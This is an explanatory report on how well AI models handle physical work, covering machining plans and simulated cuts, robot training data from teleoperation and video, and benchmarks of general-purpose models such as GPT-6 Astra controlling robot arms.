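The level gap between the designer and the best model was 53 points according to the experts but 15 according to the AI grader, which gave people lower scores than the experts did and models higher ones. Geometric measures did not agree closely with the experts either, according to a July summary by McCarthy and Perrett (2026). This is a problem for both training and testing, because developers have no cheap, reliable way to score whether designers would accept a model's changes.

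Singh and colleagues found that editing was much easier for models than building from scratch, but the edits they tested were simple. Models succeeded in 247 of 248 cases where the part was one independent block, but in only 40% to 46% of cases where the construction involved joins, cuts or several bodies, as real requests usually do.

The three models in Autodesk's comparison date from late 2025, and models have improved quickly since then. On Chen and colleagues' benchmark, Astra scored nearly 27 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 53-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of the gap at the end of 2026, though the newer results don't suggest that it had closed.

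### The impossible clamp and the bending rod

Karvonen's April 2025 machining test is out of date, but the models' two main errors show what a cutting plan has to get right. The part is a thin brass rod, 4.76 mm (3/16 inch) in diameter and more than ten times as long. It has flat faces and threaded holes near one end and, near the other, a hole drilled through at right angles to them. Of the models Karvonen tried, only Gemini 2.5 Pro could describe the part reasonably well, and only in about one attempt in four. Its usual milling plan was as follows.

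1. Slide one end of the rod into a collet block, a block with a sleeve that tightens round the rod, and clamp the block in a vise.
2. Mill the flat faces and drill the threaded holes at the exposed end.
3. Turn the block 90 degrees in the vise, so that a different side of the rod faces the drill.
4. Drill the remaining hole near the other end.

The fourth step is impossible because the other end is still inside the block. Suppose the block covers the first 20 mm of the rod and the hole belongs 8 mm from the end. Turning the block changes which side of the rod faces up but doesn't move the rod lengthwise, so the hole's position stays behind the block's wall. A machinist would have to take the rod out and grip it somewhere else, and Karvonen warns against gripping the fine brass threads.

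The second error concerns stiffness. A standard formula gives the distance by which a rod gripped at one end bends when a force pushes its free end sideways:

deflection = *F L*³ / (3 *E I*)

*F* is the force, *L* is the length sticking out, and *E* is the stiffness of the material, about 100,000 newtons per square millimetre for brass. *I* describes the cross-section. For a round rod of diameter *d*, it is π*d*⁴/64, or 25.2 mm⁴ when *d* is 4.76 mm. Under a force of 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water, a rod sticking out by 50 mm bends by 20 × 125,000 / (3 × 100,000 × 25.2) = 0.33 mm.

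| Length sticking out | Length divided by diameter | Deflection | Error in diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 mm | 2.9 | 0.007 mm | 0.015 mm |
| 25 mm | 5.3 | 0.041 mm | 0.083 mm |
| 50 mm | 10.5 | 0.331 mm | 0.661 mm |

On a lathe, the rod bends away from the tool. The tool then removes too little material all the way around, so the error in diameter is twice the deflection. Because the deflection is largest at the free end and almost nothing at the grip, a rod that should be straight comes out tapered. The real error would be somewhat smaller, since the cutting force drops as the rod bends away. The table shows the reason for machinists' rule of thumb that a part needs special care once its length exceeds three times its diameter.

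Gemini usually ignored the problem. When Karvonen raised it, the model suggested a tailstock, a support that presses on the free end, which can make a thin brass rod bow. Karvonen's solution is to start with a bar 19 mm thick and cut it to the final diameter in one deep pass, so that thick, uncut metal always supports the part next to the tool. The bar is four times as thick as the finished rod, and *I* grows with the fourth power of the diameter, so it is 4⁴ = 256 times as stiff. Even with ten times the cutting force, it would bend by only 0.013 mm at 50 mm. The usual textbook advice is to take several light passes, which would leave the last cuts on a thin, unsupported rod. The formula is in textbooks too, and a model of 2025 could probably have recited it, but it did not reliably recognize when the formula mattered.

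### Scored plans and simulated cuts

Karvonen judged the plans by reading them. *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, by Andy, a mechanical engineer and co-founder of Amodo, describes an automatic test from 2026. Models receive an engineering drawing and return a list of lathe operations, and a program applies 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks to tool choice, order and dimensions. Models sometimes produced a working plan for the simpler of two parts, but never for the other. Telling them to review their answers did not help, even with twenty lines of hints about common mistakes.

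A plan generally needs to pass every check, because one mistake can spoil all the cuts after it. If a plan has 40 independent checks and a model passes each with a probability of 95%, the whole plan works 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13% of the time. This rises to 45% at 98% per check and 67% at 99%. The errors in the test were not independent, since forgetting the tailstock support failed several checks at once. The outlook is therefore better than the calculation suggests, because a model that learned to include the support would pass all of those checks.

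Some earlier weaknesses had faded. When Andy offered the models a bar that was long enough for the part but left only 5 mm for gripping the bar and cutting the part free, every model rejected it every time. But they still confused a 12 mm diameter with an 8 mm one, or stopped a cut exactly at the end of the part, leaving no room for the tool that separates it from the bar.

The newest results come from *MillBill* (2026), a November paper by researchers in Russia. They tested Astra and Opus 5.5 on 100 parts from GrabCAD, an online library where engineers share designs. Each model was given the part, the stock and a list of available cutters, and wrote its own programs to work out the tool movements and produce G-code, with a budget of $2 per part and no feedback. A simulator then made the cuts and measured how much of the finished surface lay within 0.1 mm of the design.

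| System | Surface within 0.1 mm |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own code | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing its own code | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, writing its own code | 7.9% |
| MillBill, with Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% |
| MillBill, with no language model | 97.0% |

Qwen's 7.9% is below the 10.6% that the uncut stock would have scored. In MillBill, the same small model chooses operations, tools and cutting speeds, while conventional software calculates every movement, simulates the result and reports errors to the model. Without the model, that software follows standard shop practice and scores 97.0%, so the model added less than half a percentage point.

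Using general tools such as Python, Astra came within about three percentage points of software designed for the job, on parts that mostly needed more than one setup. Its ability at programming and geometry seems to have carried over to machining, though OpenAI may also have trained it on similar tasks. The percentages measure how much surface area is within tolerance, not how many parts a customer would accept. A part with 94% of its surface in tolerance is scrap if the other 6% includes the hole for a bearing.

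### What the simulators miss

These tests weaken the premise that physical fields lack verifiers. Software can measure a CAD model, simulate loads on it and simulate cutting it. MillBill takes about 16 minutes per part, mostly to calculate and check tool movements, so 1,000 copies would need about 11 days to process a million parts. This is much slower than running short programs against their tests, but much faster than making a million parts.

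The difficulty is in what such software leaves out.

| Fault | MillBill's cutting simulator | Finite-element analysis of the finished part |
|---|---|---|
| The cutter gouges the surface | Detects it | Misses it |
| The clamp covers the place to be cut | Misses it | Misses it |
| The part bends or vibrates during cutting | Misses it | Misses it |
| The tool wears down | Misses it | Misses it |
| The part breaks under its working load | Misses it | Detects it, if the load is right |

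Both of Gemini's errors from 2025 could pass the cutting simulator. The simulator has no clamps, so drilling a hole inside the collet block would count as a success, and the thin rod would come out perfectly straight. Training a model with this simulator as its verifier would not reward it for leaving room for the clamp.

Developers could fix some of this. Clamps have simple shapes, and the bending formula takes one line of code. Chatter, the rapid vibration of part and tool against each other, is much harder because it depends on how a particular machine, tool and workpiece vibrate together, and this changes as the tool wears. Finite-element analysis has a different weakness because somebody has to specify the loads. Singh and colleagues had to invent loads for their parts because the source files included none, and their analysis covers only single parts under steady loads. If a designer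 forgets that people will stand on a bracket, the analysis can show that it is strong enough even though it will break under their weight.

Cost and long-term quality are further from automation. A plan can produce a perfect part and still lose money by using too many setups, and the best plan depends on the shop's machines, the order size and the delivery date. Karvonen notes that some defects show up only as a slightly higher failure rate years later. Cutting simulators don't show these defects, and training runs are too short to observe them.

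### Knowledge inside workshops

MillBill's success without a language model suggests that much of the knowledge used in ordinary machining is explicit, recorded in tables of threads, cutting speeds and standard sequences that programmers can turn into rules. Tacit knowledge matters most for problems the simulator doesn't detect. Karvonen's examples include starting from an oversized bar, leaving a small nub so that the finished part doesn't fall and damage its threads, and checking that a standard starter drill won't hit a nearby shoulder. Karvonen's essay made these examples public, so newer models may have learned them, and the brass part is no longer a clean test.

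Andy suspects that machine shops also have a valuable training set "buried in dusty, oily hard drives", consisting of drawings, the G-code that made each part and the inspection documents. These files would supply both examples and some evidence of whether the parts were made correctly. Shops keep them private, but money can help with access. Li and colleagues, for instance, drew partly on a purchased collection of about 200,000 industrial records, including CAD files and drawings.

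Little machining data is public. In *CNCGEN*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to plan machining, using about 50,000 synthetic examples that a program generated from families of standard parts. They also collected 800 records of real CNC jobs and used them only for testing. Their evaluation divides the workpiece into cells 4 mm wide, which is far too coarse to show whether a part meets an ordinary tolerance.

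Even complete files leave out much of the reasoning. G-code shows that a machinist started from a 19 mm bar, but not that a thinner one bent on the first attempt. Civil engineering drawings lose information in a similar way when printed, because the CAD files sort lines into layers, such as reinforcement and outline, that the printed sheet no longer shows. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the best model scored above 90% at reading printed sheets and redrawing single pages, but 60% at assigning lines to the right layers and 48% at designing a new sheet from changed dimensions.

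It is also unclear how well a model trained on private records would handle kinds of work those records don't cover. Zhang and colleagues trained a small open model on their CAD programs, in one version leaving out ten families of mechanical parts. Training improved the model's results on the kinds of part it had seen, but it remained much weaker on the omitted families. A larger model might generalise better. If machining is similar, a company would need records from many kinds of workshop, and the unusual jobs, which depend most on tacit knowledge, would be the hardest to cover.

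## Robots trained on recorded movements

A CNC machine can follow a list of coordinates blindly because a machinist has clamped the metal in a known place. A robot clearing a kitchen table has to find each cup, grip it firmly enough to lift but not crush it, and adjust if it slips. Most developers now train robots for such work by having them imitate recorded movements. Few such recordings existed until robotics companies began making them, so the premise that physical fields lack records looks strongest in robot control.

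### Why physical control is hard

A chatbot can pause mid-sentence without spoiling the sentence, but a robot arm carrying a full glass needs a steady stream of commands. *From π0 to π0.7*, a tutorial on robot models, points out that while the arm moves, new camera images keep arriving, objects slip and delays add up. If a robot takes 50 commands a second, a 20-second movement requires 1,000 commands, and a program that needs half a second to decide is always 25 commands behind.

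Touching things makes control harder still. To lift a glass between two fingers, a gripper must squeeze hard enough for friction to hold the weight:

squeeze per finger = weight / (2 × friction coefficient)

A half-kilogram glass weighs 4.9 newtons. To hold it between two fingers, a robot has to press with 4.9 newtons per finger if the friction coefficient is 0.5, and with 12.3 newtons if the glass is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.2. A camera may not show this difference in friction, but a person feels the glass begin to slide. Moving around requires less precision. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, note that a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. They give this as a main reason why robots already deliver food and inspect underwater pipelines commercially, while most work that involves handling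 objects remains in the laboratory.

Errors compound over the steps of a chore. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step chore 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time and a thirty-step chore 21% of the time. Some mistakes, such as dropping an egg, are final, but a robot can recover from others, such as letting a towel slip out of the gripper. If it notices each failure and can try once more, it gets each step right 1 − 0.05² = 99.75% of the time and completes the ten-step chore 97.5% of the time.

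### How a robot learns by imitation

A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. In a vision-language-action model, the policy is a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction, such as "fold the towel", directly to movements. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the usual way to train such a policy, called behavioural cloning.

1. A person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints.
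2. The training program shows the model one moment from the recording.
3. The model predicts the robot's next movements, for example as a list of joint angles.
4. The program measures how far the prediction is from what the person actually did, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

The method closely resembles pretraining on text, except that the model learns to predict the next movement instead of the next word. Developers rarely start with an untrained network. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, Physical Intelligence built its model π0.7 on a four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 language model and added a network of 860 million parameters to generate the movements. The language model can already interpret phrases like "mug" and "next to the plate" to some degree, so the recordings mainly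 have to teach it how to move.

Recordings of correct movements give a policy little practice at recovering from mistakes, a weakness that may also have held back the small model trained on spatial puzzles. Suppose a policy makes a mistake once in 10,000 commands on a task that takes 1,000 commands. If the robot recovers immediately, it sends 0.1 bad commands per attempt on average. If a single mistake takes it into situations that no recording covers, and every later command is bad too, the average is about 48. Many laboratories therefore use variants of a method called DAgger, in which a person shows the correct action in situations the robot has got itself into, and the training program adds these corrections to the recordings.

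Robots can also learn from their own attempts. Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist policies for folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes, then included the specialists' attempts in the training data for π0.7. *π0.7* (2026) reports that this single model matches the specialists' success rates. Each recording is labeled for speed and quality, so the model can learn from clumsy attempts without learning to imitate them.

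### Where the recordings come from

Developers have five main sources of data, and each has a different shortage.

| Source | Movements in a form the robot can use | Touch and force | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| People operating robots remotely | Yes, exactly | Usually missing | Every hour takes a robot and an operator |
| People wearing sensor gloves or similar devices | Nearly | Sometimes recorded | Special equipment for each worker |
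| People wearing cameras | Only as estimates from the images | Missing | Human hands differ from grippers |
| Ordinary video | Only as poor estimates | Missing | Usually a single, uncontrolled viewpoint |
| Simulation | Yes, exactly | Calculated, often wrongly | Unrealistic contact between objects |

Recordings made by remote operation, or teleoperation, match the robot best because the movements come from the robot itself, but they are slow to collect. The roboticist Ken Goldberg has remarked that eight hours of this tedious work yields only eight hours of data (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*). Potter adds that operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching, which makes them clumsy, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. The largest open collection of robots performing tasks, ABC-130K, holds 3,500 hours, according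 to the newsletter Understanding AI.

Filming people with wearable cameras is much cheaper. In May 2026, the startup Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free so that it could film the work with cameras under the brims of its cleaners' caps and sell the recordings. By September, the company Lightwheel had released 100,000 hours of first-person video of people cleaning, assembling things and working in shops, according to Paxton's *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel* (2026). But the video doesn't contain robot commands, so somebody has to estimate how the hands moved and convert that into movements for a gripper. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed expert's estimate that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to film and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare. It also notes that EgoScale, which reported gains from pretraining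 on human video, still used matched recordings of people and robots and then trained further on robots.

At those prices, a million hours would cost 600 to 800 million yuan, or roughly $100 million. According to Lichtenberg, investors put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robot startups in the first eleven months of 2026, so a million hours is affordable. A billion hours would cost about $100 billion at the same rate.

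Ordinary video is the most plentiful source of recorded movement, but it is also the hardest to use. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage, much of it showing people cooking, folding and stacking things. Software can roughly track a hand in two-dimensional video, but a robot needs precise three-dimensional positions, and Goldberg did not expect researchers to be able to extract these from video in the foreseeable future.

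Robots that already do useful work can also record themselves. Goldberg, who co-founded Ambi Robotics, reports that the company's warehouse robots collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. Such data improves the robots, which lets them take on more work and collect more data. But a company needs a fairly capable robot to begin with. Deepak Pathak, who runs the startup Skild, described this to Understanding AI as a chicken-and-egg problem.

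### The simulation gap

A company can produce more simulated recordings by buying more computers, and for walking this has worked very well. Figure had a virtual copy of its humanoid robot try to walk millions of times while a program scored each attempt, which provided years of practice in a few hours. The resulting policy also worked on the physical robot. Skild trained a policy for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and it could still control a four-legged robot after engineers sawed the legs in half.

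Handling objects is hard to learn through reinforcement learning, partly because a robot that starts with random movements almost never succeeds, and the method needs some successes to learn from. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. When they rewarded only complete success, the robot learned nothing. When they also rewarded intermediate steps, such as picking up the hammer, it learned in 50 hours but hammered awkwardly. With 25 recorded demonstrations by a person, it learned in about six hours and hammered better.

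The other obstacle is the simulation gap, the difference between behaviour in a simulator and in the real world. The robot's awkward grip would probably have failed on a real hammer, because the simulator did not model friction accurately. Goldberg explains that handling objects depends on tiny deformations, shifting points of contact and microscopic roughness, which are very hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

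One response to the gap between simulation and reality is to vary the simulation so widely that reality looks like another variation. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated movements in 94,200 different environments, and a policy trained on them could put a real apple on a real plate. They used only rigid and hinged objects, leaving out cloth, rope, food, liquids and tight insertions, which simulators handle worst. The result is good evidence that variety can close the gap where the physics is simple, but much housework and nearly all assembly fall outside those limits.

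### How large the data gap is

Potter cites Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist. The largest models train on tens of trillions. Comparing this with robot data requires converting tokens into time. If a token is three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading the whole stock would take 15 billion hours, or 1.7 million years.

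Goldberg does the same kind of conversion, starting from the text and images used to train one large model. A person would need about 100,000 years, or 876 million hours, to read or view them. At the reading speed above, that is 17.5 trillion tokens, which agrees with Potter's figure for the largest models. Goldberg compared this with the largest dataset from remotely operated robots reported by August 2025, which amounted to about one year, and observed that at that rate a robot with a ChatGPT-sized dataset would arrive in 100,000 years.

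The rate later changed. Generalist, a company that makes models for robots, announced in April 2026 that it had half a million hours of recordings, mostly from devices that people wear while they work. In September, 新智元's *全球最大，谷歌Figure排队买！这个团队，撑起硅谷最火机器人* (2026), a Chinese news report, said that Dyna Robotics' model Dyna-2 was trained on up to a million hours of data.

| Collection | Hours | Years of continuous recording |
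|---|---|---|
| Text and images behind a large model, at human speed | 876,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Dyna-2 | up to 1,000,000 | 114 |
| GEN-1, Generalist's model | 500,000 | 57 |
| Ambi's parcel-sorting robots | 193,000 | 22 |
| Lightwheel's open first-person video | 100,000 | 11 |
| π0, Physical Intelligence's 2024 model | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| ABC-130K, open robot recordings | 3,500 | 0.4 |

By this measure, the gap fell from a factor of about 100,000 to under 1,000 in a little over a year. The comparison overstates the progress, because many of the hours in the newer collections show people rather than robots. Some hours are also less useful than others for training a general-purpose robot, which needs variety. Ambi's 22 years of data would already have exceeded the one-year dataset in Goldberg's comparison, but they cover a narrow range of tasks.

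Reading time is a crude measure. The investment firm Wing argues in *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* that robot data holds little information per second, since thirty frames of a gripper approaching a cup contain less information than thirty tokens of text. That would make the true gap larger. The same page quotes a much smaller estimate by Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence, who compared the company's data with the datasets used to train models on images and text together and found a difference of 10 to 100 times. His comparison seems closer to what a robot needs, because a vision-language-action model inherits its knowledge of language and does not have to relearn it from recordings of movement.

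Estimates of how much data would be enough are guesses by analogy. Tan Ping, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, estimated from the learning efficiency of language models that a billion hours would be needed, according to 财新网's *具身智能训练面临数据瓶颈 行业探索多样化采集* (2026). Tan added that nobody knows how to weigh quantity against quality. *机器人开始“补脑”，卡在数据和算力上* (郑, 2026) reports that Zhang Yiming, who heads a robotics research institute at Guosheng Securities, told an industry forum in November that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic want about a million hours of physical data and will probably want more than ten million the following year. Zhang attributed this to the founder of a data-collection company, who has an interest in describing demand as strong, so the figures are better evidence of how sellers see the market than of what the laboratories have ordered.

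### What dedicated robot systems can do

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated fourteen tasks on a five-step scale from early research to production deployment. The table lists seven of them.

| Task | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Over 99% reliable, close to human speed |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | About 95% accurate, four times slower than a worker |
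| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Works in unfamiliar homes, but often not at the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Separate subtasks only, never a whole kitchen |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | Only ports that are easy to reach |
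| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | One type of plank, with a person driving the screws |

The warehouse figure comes from interviews with roboticists, who thought that reliability might even reach 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan picks objects as different as books and bags of sweets, and calls a person when it cannot handle an item. It succeeds partly because Amazon designed its surroundings to suit it. Slowness is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a robot that is three times slower than a person but works 20 hours a day does nearly seven hours of human work. A robot that is ten times slower does only two.

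On harder tasks, robots are often unreliable and work only in a narrow range of situations. Physical Intelligence's robot averaged a 52% success rate on the chores in Benjie Holson's "Robot Olympics". If a chore has ten steps, that rate implies that each step succeeds about 94% of the time. Some failures had nothing to do with learning, since the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve of a dress shirt. The robot could turn a key in a lock, but Rivière and Denain observe that it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks.

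Generalist's GEN-1 made the largest reported gain in reliability. The company pretrained it on recordings from the wearable devices, without any robot data, and then trained it on about one hour of robot data for each task.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 (November 2025) | GEN-1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
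| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first column of results shows how much pretraining matters, as Physical Intelligence's comparison did. The improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to attribute to data, because Generalist also changed its algorithms, used more computing power and added reinforcement learning. Generalist supports its 99% figures with long runs without human help, including 1,800 blocks and 100 phones packed in a row. A robot that failed more than about 0.2% of the time would be very unlikely to complete the run of blocks. The run of phones is weaker evidence, since a robot with a 3% failure rate would pack 100 in a row about one time in twenty. Generalist concedes that other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

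### Transfer to new homes, objects and robots

GEN-1's results come from repeating set tasks, so they are weak evidence of how it would do in a stranger's kitchen. Physical Intelligence's model π0.5 learned from recordings in about 104 homes and could then tidy bedrooms in others, and its π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar pieces of clothing in a new home. Rivière and Denain caution that robots may adapt more easily to a new house than to a nearly full dishwasher or dried food on a plate, which nobody had tested.

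With π0.7, the company tested transfer to new tasks by asking a robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, which it had not taught the robot to do. The robot made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, and after several coached attempts the engineers trained a second program to give the same instructions automatically. A search of the training data found two episodes in which a different robot pushed an air fryer shut, along with some related recordings from an open dataset. The model had to combine these recordings with what it had learned from images and text.

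Transfer between robots was stronger. Physical Intelligence had recorded laundry folding on a pair of small arms, and π0.7 then folded T-shirts with two much larger and heavier industrial arms, for which the company had no laundry recordings. It succeeded as often as experienced human operators did when they first tried the task on the same large arms. This matters for the data gap because recordings from one machine may also help train others.

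By February 2026, Figure's humanoid had loaded and unloaded a dishwasher, but only with larger items, and the company had not shown it doing so in a new kitchen. A robot running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 inserted power, USB and network cables into the front of a computer. Another Google DeepMind robot laced shoes at a quarter of human speed, with no test on other shoes. Skild released its S1 model in August 2026, and Understanding AI found its ability to learn new tasks from people impressive. These are all the companies' own demonstrations. General-purpose models have since begun to control robots too.

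### Scale, simulation and touch

Robotics researcher Kyle Vedder expects robots to follow the path of language models. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, he argues that early chatbots guessed confidently because imitation rewarded them for sounding right, and that reinforcement learning largely fixed this by scoring whole answers. Robot policies that only imitate are unreliable in a similar way, and people cannot keep correcting them by hand for every new task. Vedder therefore expects large-scale imitation first, then reinforcement learning in physics simulators that developers build to match real scenes.

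The analogy's weak point is that a physics simulator only approximates the world, whereas a proof checker applies exactly the rules that mathematicians use. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence also favour large-scale training, but they argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that simulated data alone cannot prepare a robot for real surroundings. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were similarly doubtful. Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually prevail, but for now he recommends combining it with conventional engineering, such as explicit geometry and motion planning, so that robots can start earning money and collecting data.

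Rodney Brooks makes a different objection in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He argues that companies which record only video leave out the touch information that makes hands skilful. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people with numbed fingertips take several times as long to light a match, even though they can still see it. If Brooks is right, more hours of the same recordings will not produce dexterity, because none of them include touch.

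Holson's experience counts against the strongest version of this claim. He chose several of the Robot Olympics chores because he thought they would need a sense of force. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he admits he "wildly underestimated" what robots can do by sight with simple grippers. Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors, yet they spread peanut butter and turned keys after training on enough demonstrations. A camera can pick up some effects of force indirectly, such as bread denting under a knife. The wearable devices may also help, because the wearer can feel the object, and this shapes the recorded movements even if the device does not measure force.

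But doing a chore about half the time is far from dexterity, and sight helps least when a gripper hides the point of contact or a wet glass looks dry. Vedder's plan does not avoid the difficulty, since simulators are least accurate about friction and contact forces. Researchers could test Brooks's claim by training the same model twice on the same demonstrations, once with touch readings and once without, and measuring how many extra hours of video the model without touch needs to match the other. Touch is only a convenience if that number is modest, but if the model without touch stops improving at 90%, no amount of video will get it to the 99% that warehouses already expect. Zhang, the securities analyst, expects recordings from tactile sensors to be among the fastest-growing kinds of robot data in 2027.

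## Robots controlled by general-purpose models

The fourth premise of the lag argument is that skill in code, mathematics and text does not transfer well enough to make up for what physical fields lack. Connecting a general-purpose model to a robot directly tests this premise, because these models have learned mostly from text, code and images. They controlled robots poorly until the summer of 2026. Since September they have beaten dedicated robot models on several benchmarks, and people disagree about why.

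The idea of using a language model to direct a robot is older than ChatGPT. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces it to SayCan, a Google system from April 2022. SayCan's language model could break the job of cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag, but other software had to move the robot. A year later, Google researchers trained a language model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations to produce RT-2, the first vision-language-action model. Its largest version could issue only one to three commands a second.

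### Ways to drive a robot

To put a plate on a stove under direct control, the model chooses each small movement and receives new camera images before choosing the next. It may set the force of every motor or, more often, the next position of the robot's hand. In the second case, a conventional program calculates the joint angles that put the hand there, which is called inverse kinematics. For example, if an arm has two 30 cm segments, its elbow must form a right angle to reach a point 42.4 cm from the shoulder.

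A model can instead write controller code, which reads the robot's sensors and computes the commands. Once running, the code reacts many times a second without waiting for the model. If engineers have already built skills such as walking at a set speed, the model only has to choose which skill to call and when. The model can also supervise a trained policy, accepting, editing or replacing each movement the policy proposes.

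| Interface | What the model supplies | How fast the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Every movement | As fast as the robot needs correcting |
| Controller code | A program, written in advance | Speed hardly matters |
| Prepared skills | The next skill to use | One decision every few seconds |
| Supervising a policy | A verdict on each proposed movement | Fast enough not to hold up the policy |

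Control speed matters most for a robot that can fall over. A humanoid whose weight sits 70 cm above its feet behaves roughly like a stick balanced on end. An uncorrected tilt of one degree grows to about 45 degrees in 1.2 seconds. If a model takes 2.5 seconds to produce each command, the robot will fall before the second command arrives.

### Anthropic's tests in July

Anthropic's researchers compared these interfaces before Astra came out, in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026). They tested twelve language models on simulated pendulums, legged robots and a robot arm, and some of the models on a real four-legged robot. The same model could look strong or weak depending on how the researchers connected it.

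Controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the models produced only 0.2 to 0.4, even without extended reasoning. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while each model decided what to do. Even so, no model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position. Under direct control, Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the four-legged robot balanced but could not make it stand up. Writing controller code worked better, with the strongest models keeping the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered stable.

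A robot arm bolted to a table cannot fall, so slowness matters much less. Each model made 200 attempts at kitchen tasks from LIBERO, a standard benchmark, choosing every movement of the hand. Success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%, and Claude Mythos Preview had the highest. Newer models did get further, more often reaching, touching and grasping the right object before they failed.

The researchers let the models move a cursor over the image from the hand's camera to check which object lay at a given point and how far away it was. With this aid, Mythos Preview's success rate on a set of ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps of the whole image, which contain similar information, barely helped. A compass reading helped every model steer the four-legged robot, which suggests that the models often had a workable plan but lost track of where the robot was and which way it faced. Longer reasoning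 did little to help most models.

Models succeeded far more often when they supervised a policy than when they controlled the robot directly, but every model did worse than the policy alone. The policy was MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, and the supervisors kept overriding movements that would have worked. Mythos Preview did this more than Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, Mythos Preview's independence from the policy helped, and it was the only model to solve a substantial share of them. This is weak evidence because each model made only 36 attempts.

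On the real robot, Grok 4.1 Fast had to walk to a table marked with a blue X, but it saw the table's reflection in a glass door and charged at the door until someone stopped the robot. No model completed a loop of the office corridors. In July, the evidence favoured the fourth premise wherever a model had to produce the movements itself, though newer models already performed much better than older ones. Mythos Preview scored 0.389 on the researchers' combined measure for all robots and tasks, compared with 0.115 for the 2025 model Claude Opus 4.

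### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. The following week Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at the company, connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and had it copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams reports that the fifth attempt was astonishingly good. A painting is hard to score, but others soon ran tests that are easier to interpret.

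RoboCurve, a group that tests language models on robots, had Astra control two real robot arms. At each step, the model received three camera views and the arms' current state, then chose a position, an orientation and a grip for each hand. According to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra picked up a red block and put it in a bowl in 19 of 20 tries, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 8. Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20 tries. It usually found the piece, gripped the knob and carried it to the slot, then failed in the last few millimetres. Twenty tries are too few to measure either success rate precisely, but the difference between the two tasks is too large to be luck.

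Larger tests followed. Williams notes that Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot control, ahead of specialised models including Physical Intelligence's π0.5. In October, Nvidia published results on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated object-handling tasks. O'Shei (2026) notes in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* that an agent running Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, against 51.0% for specialised robot models on the same leaderboard. 宋 (2026) adds in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* that the higher figure depended on running Astra inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When Astra generated the movements directly, it scored 66.3%, still above the specialised models.

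O'Shei points out that results in simulation often do not hold up on real machines. The Ember-0 benchmark from XDOF, a robot infrastructure company, is a useful check because it uses a real two-armed robot, with 16 tasks and 30 tries at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) gives a success rate of 19.6% for the September model and 41.2% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17. The newer model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had done before on this benchmark. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt task in all 143 valid attempts.

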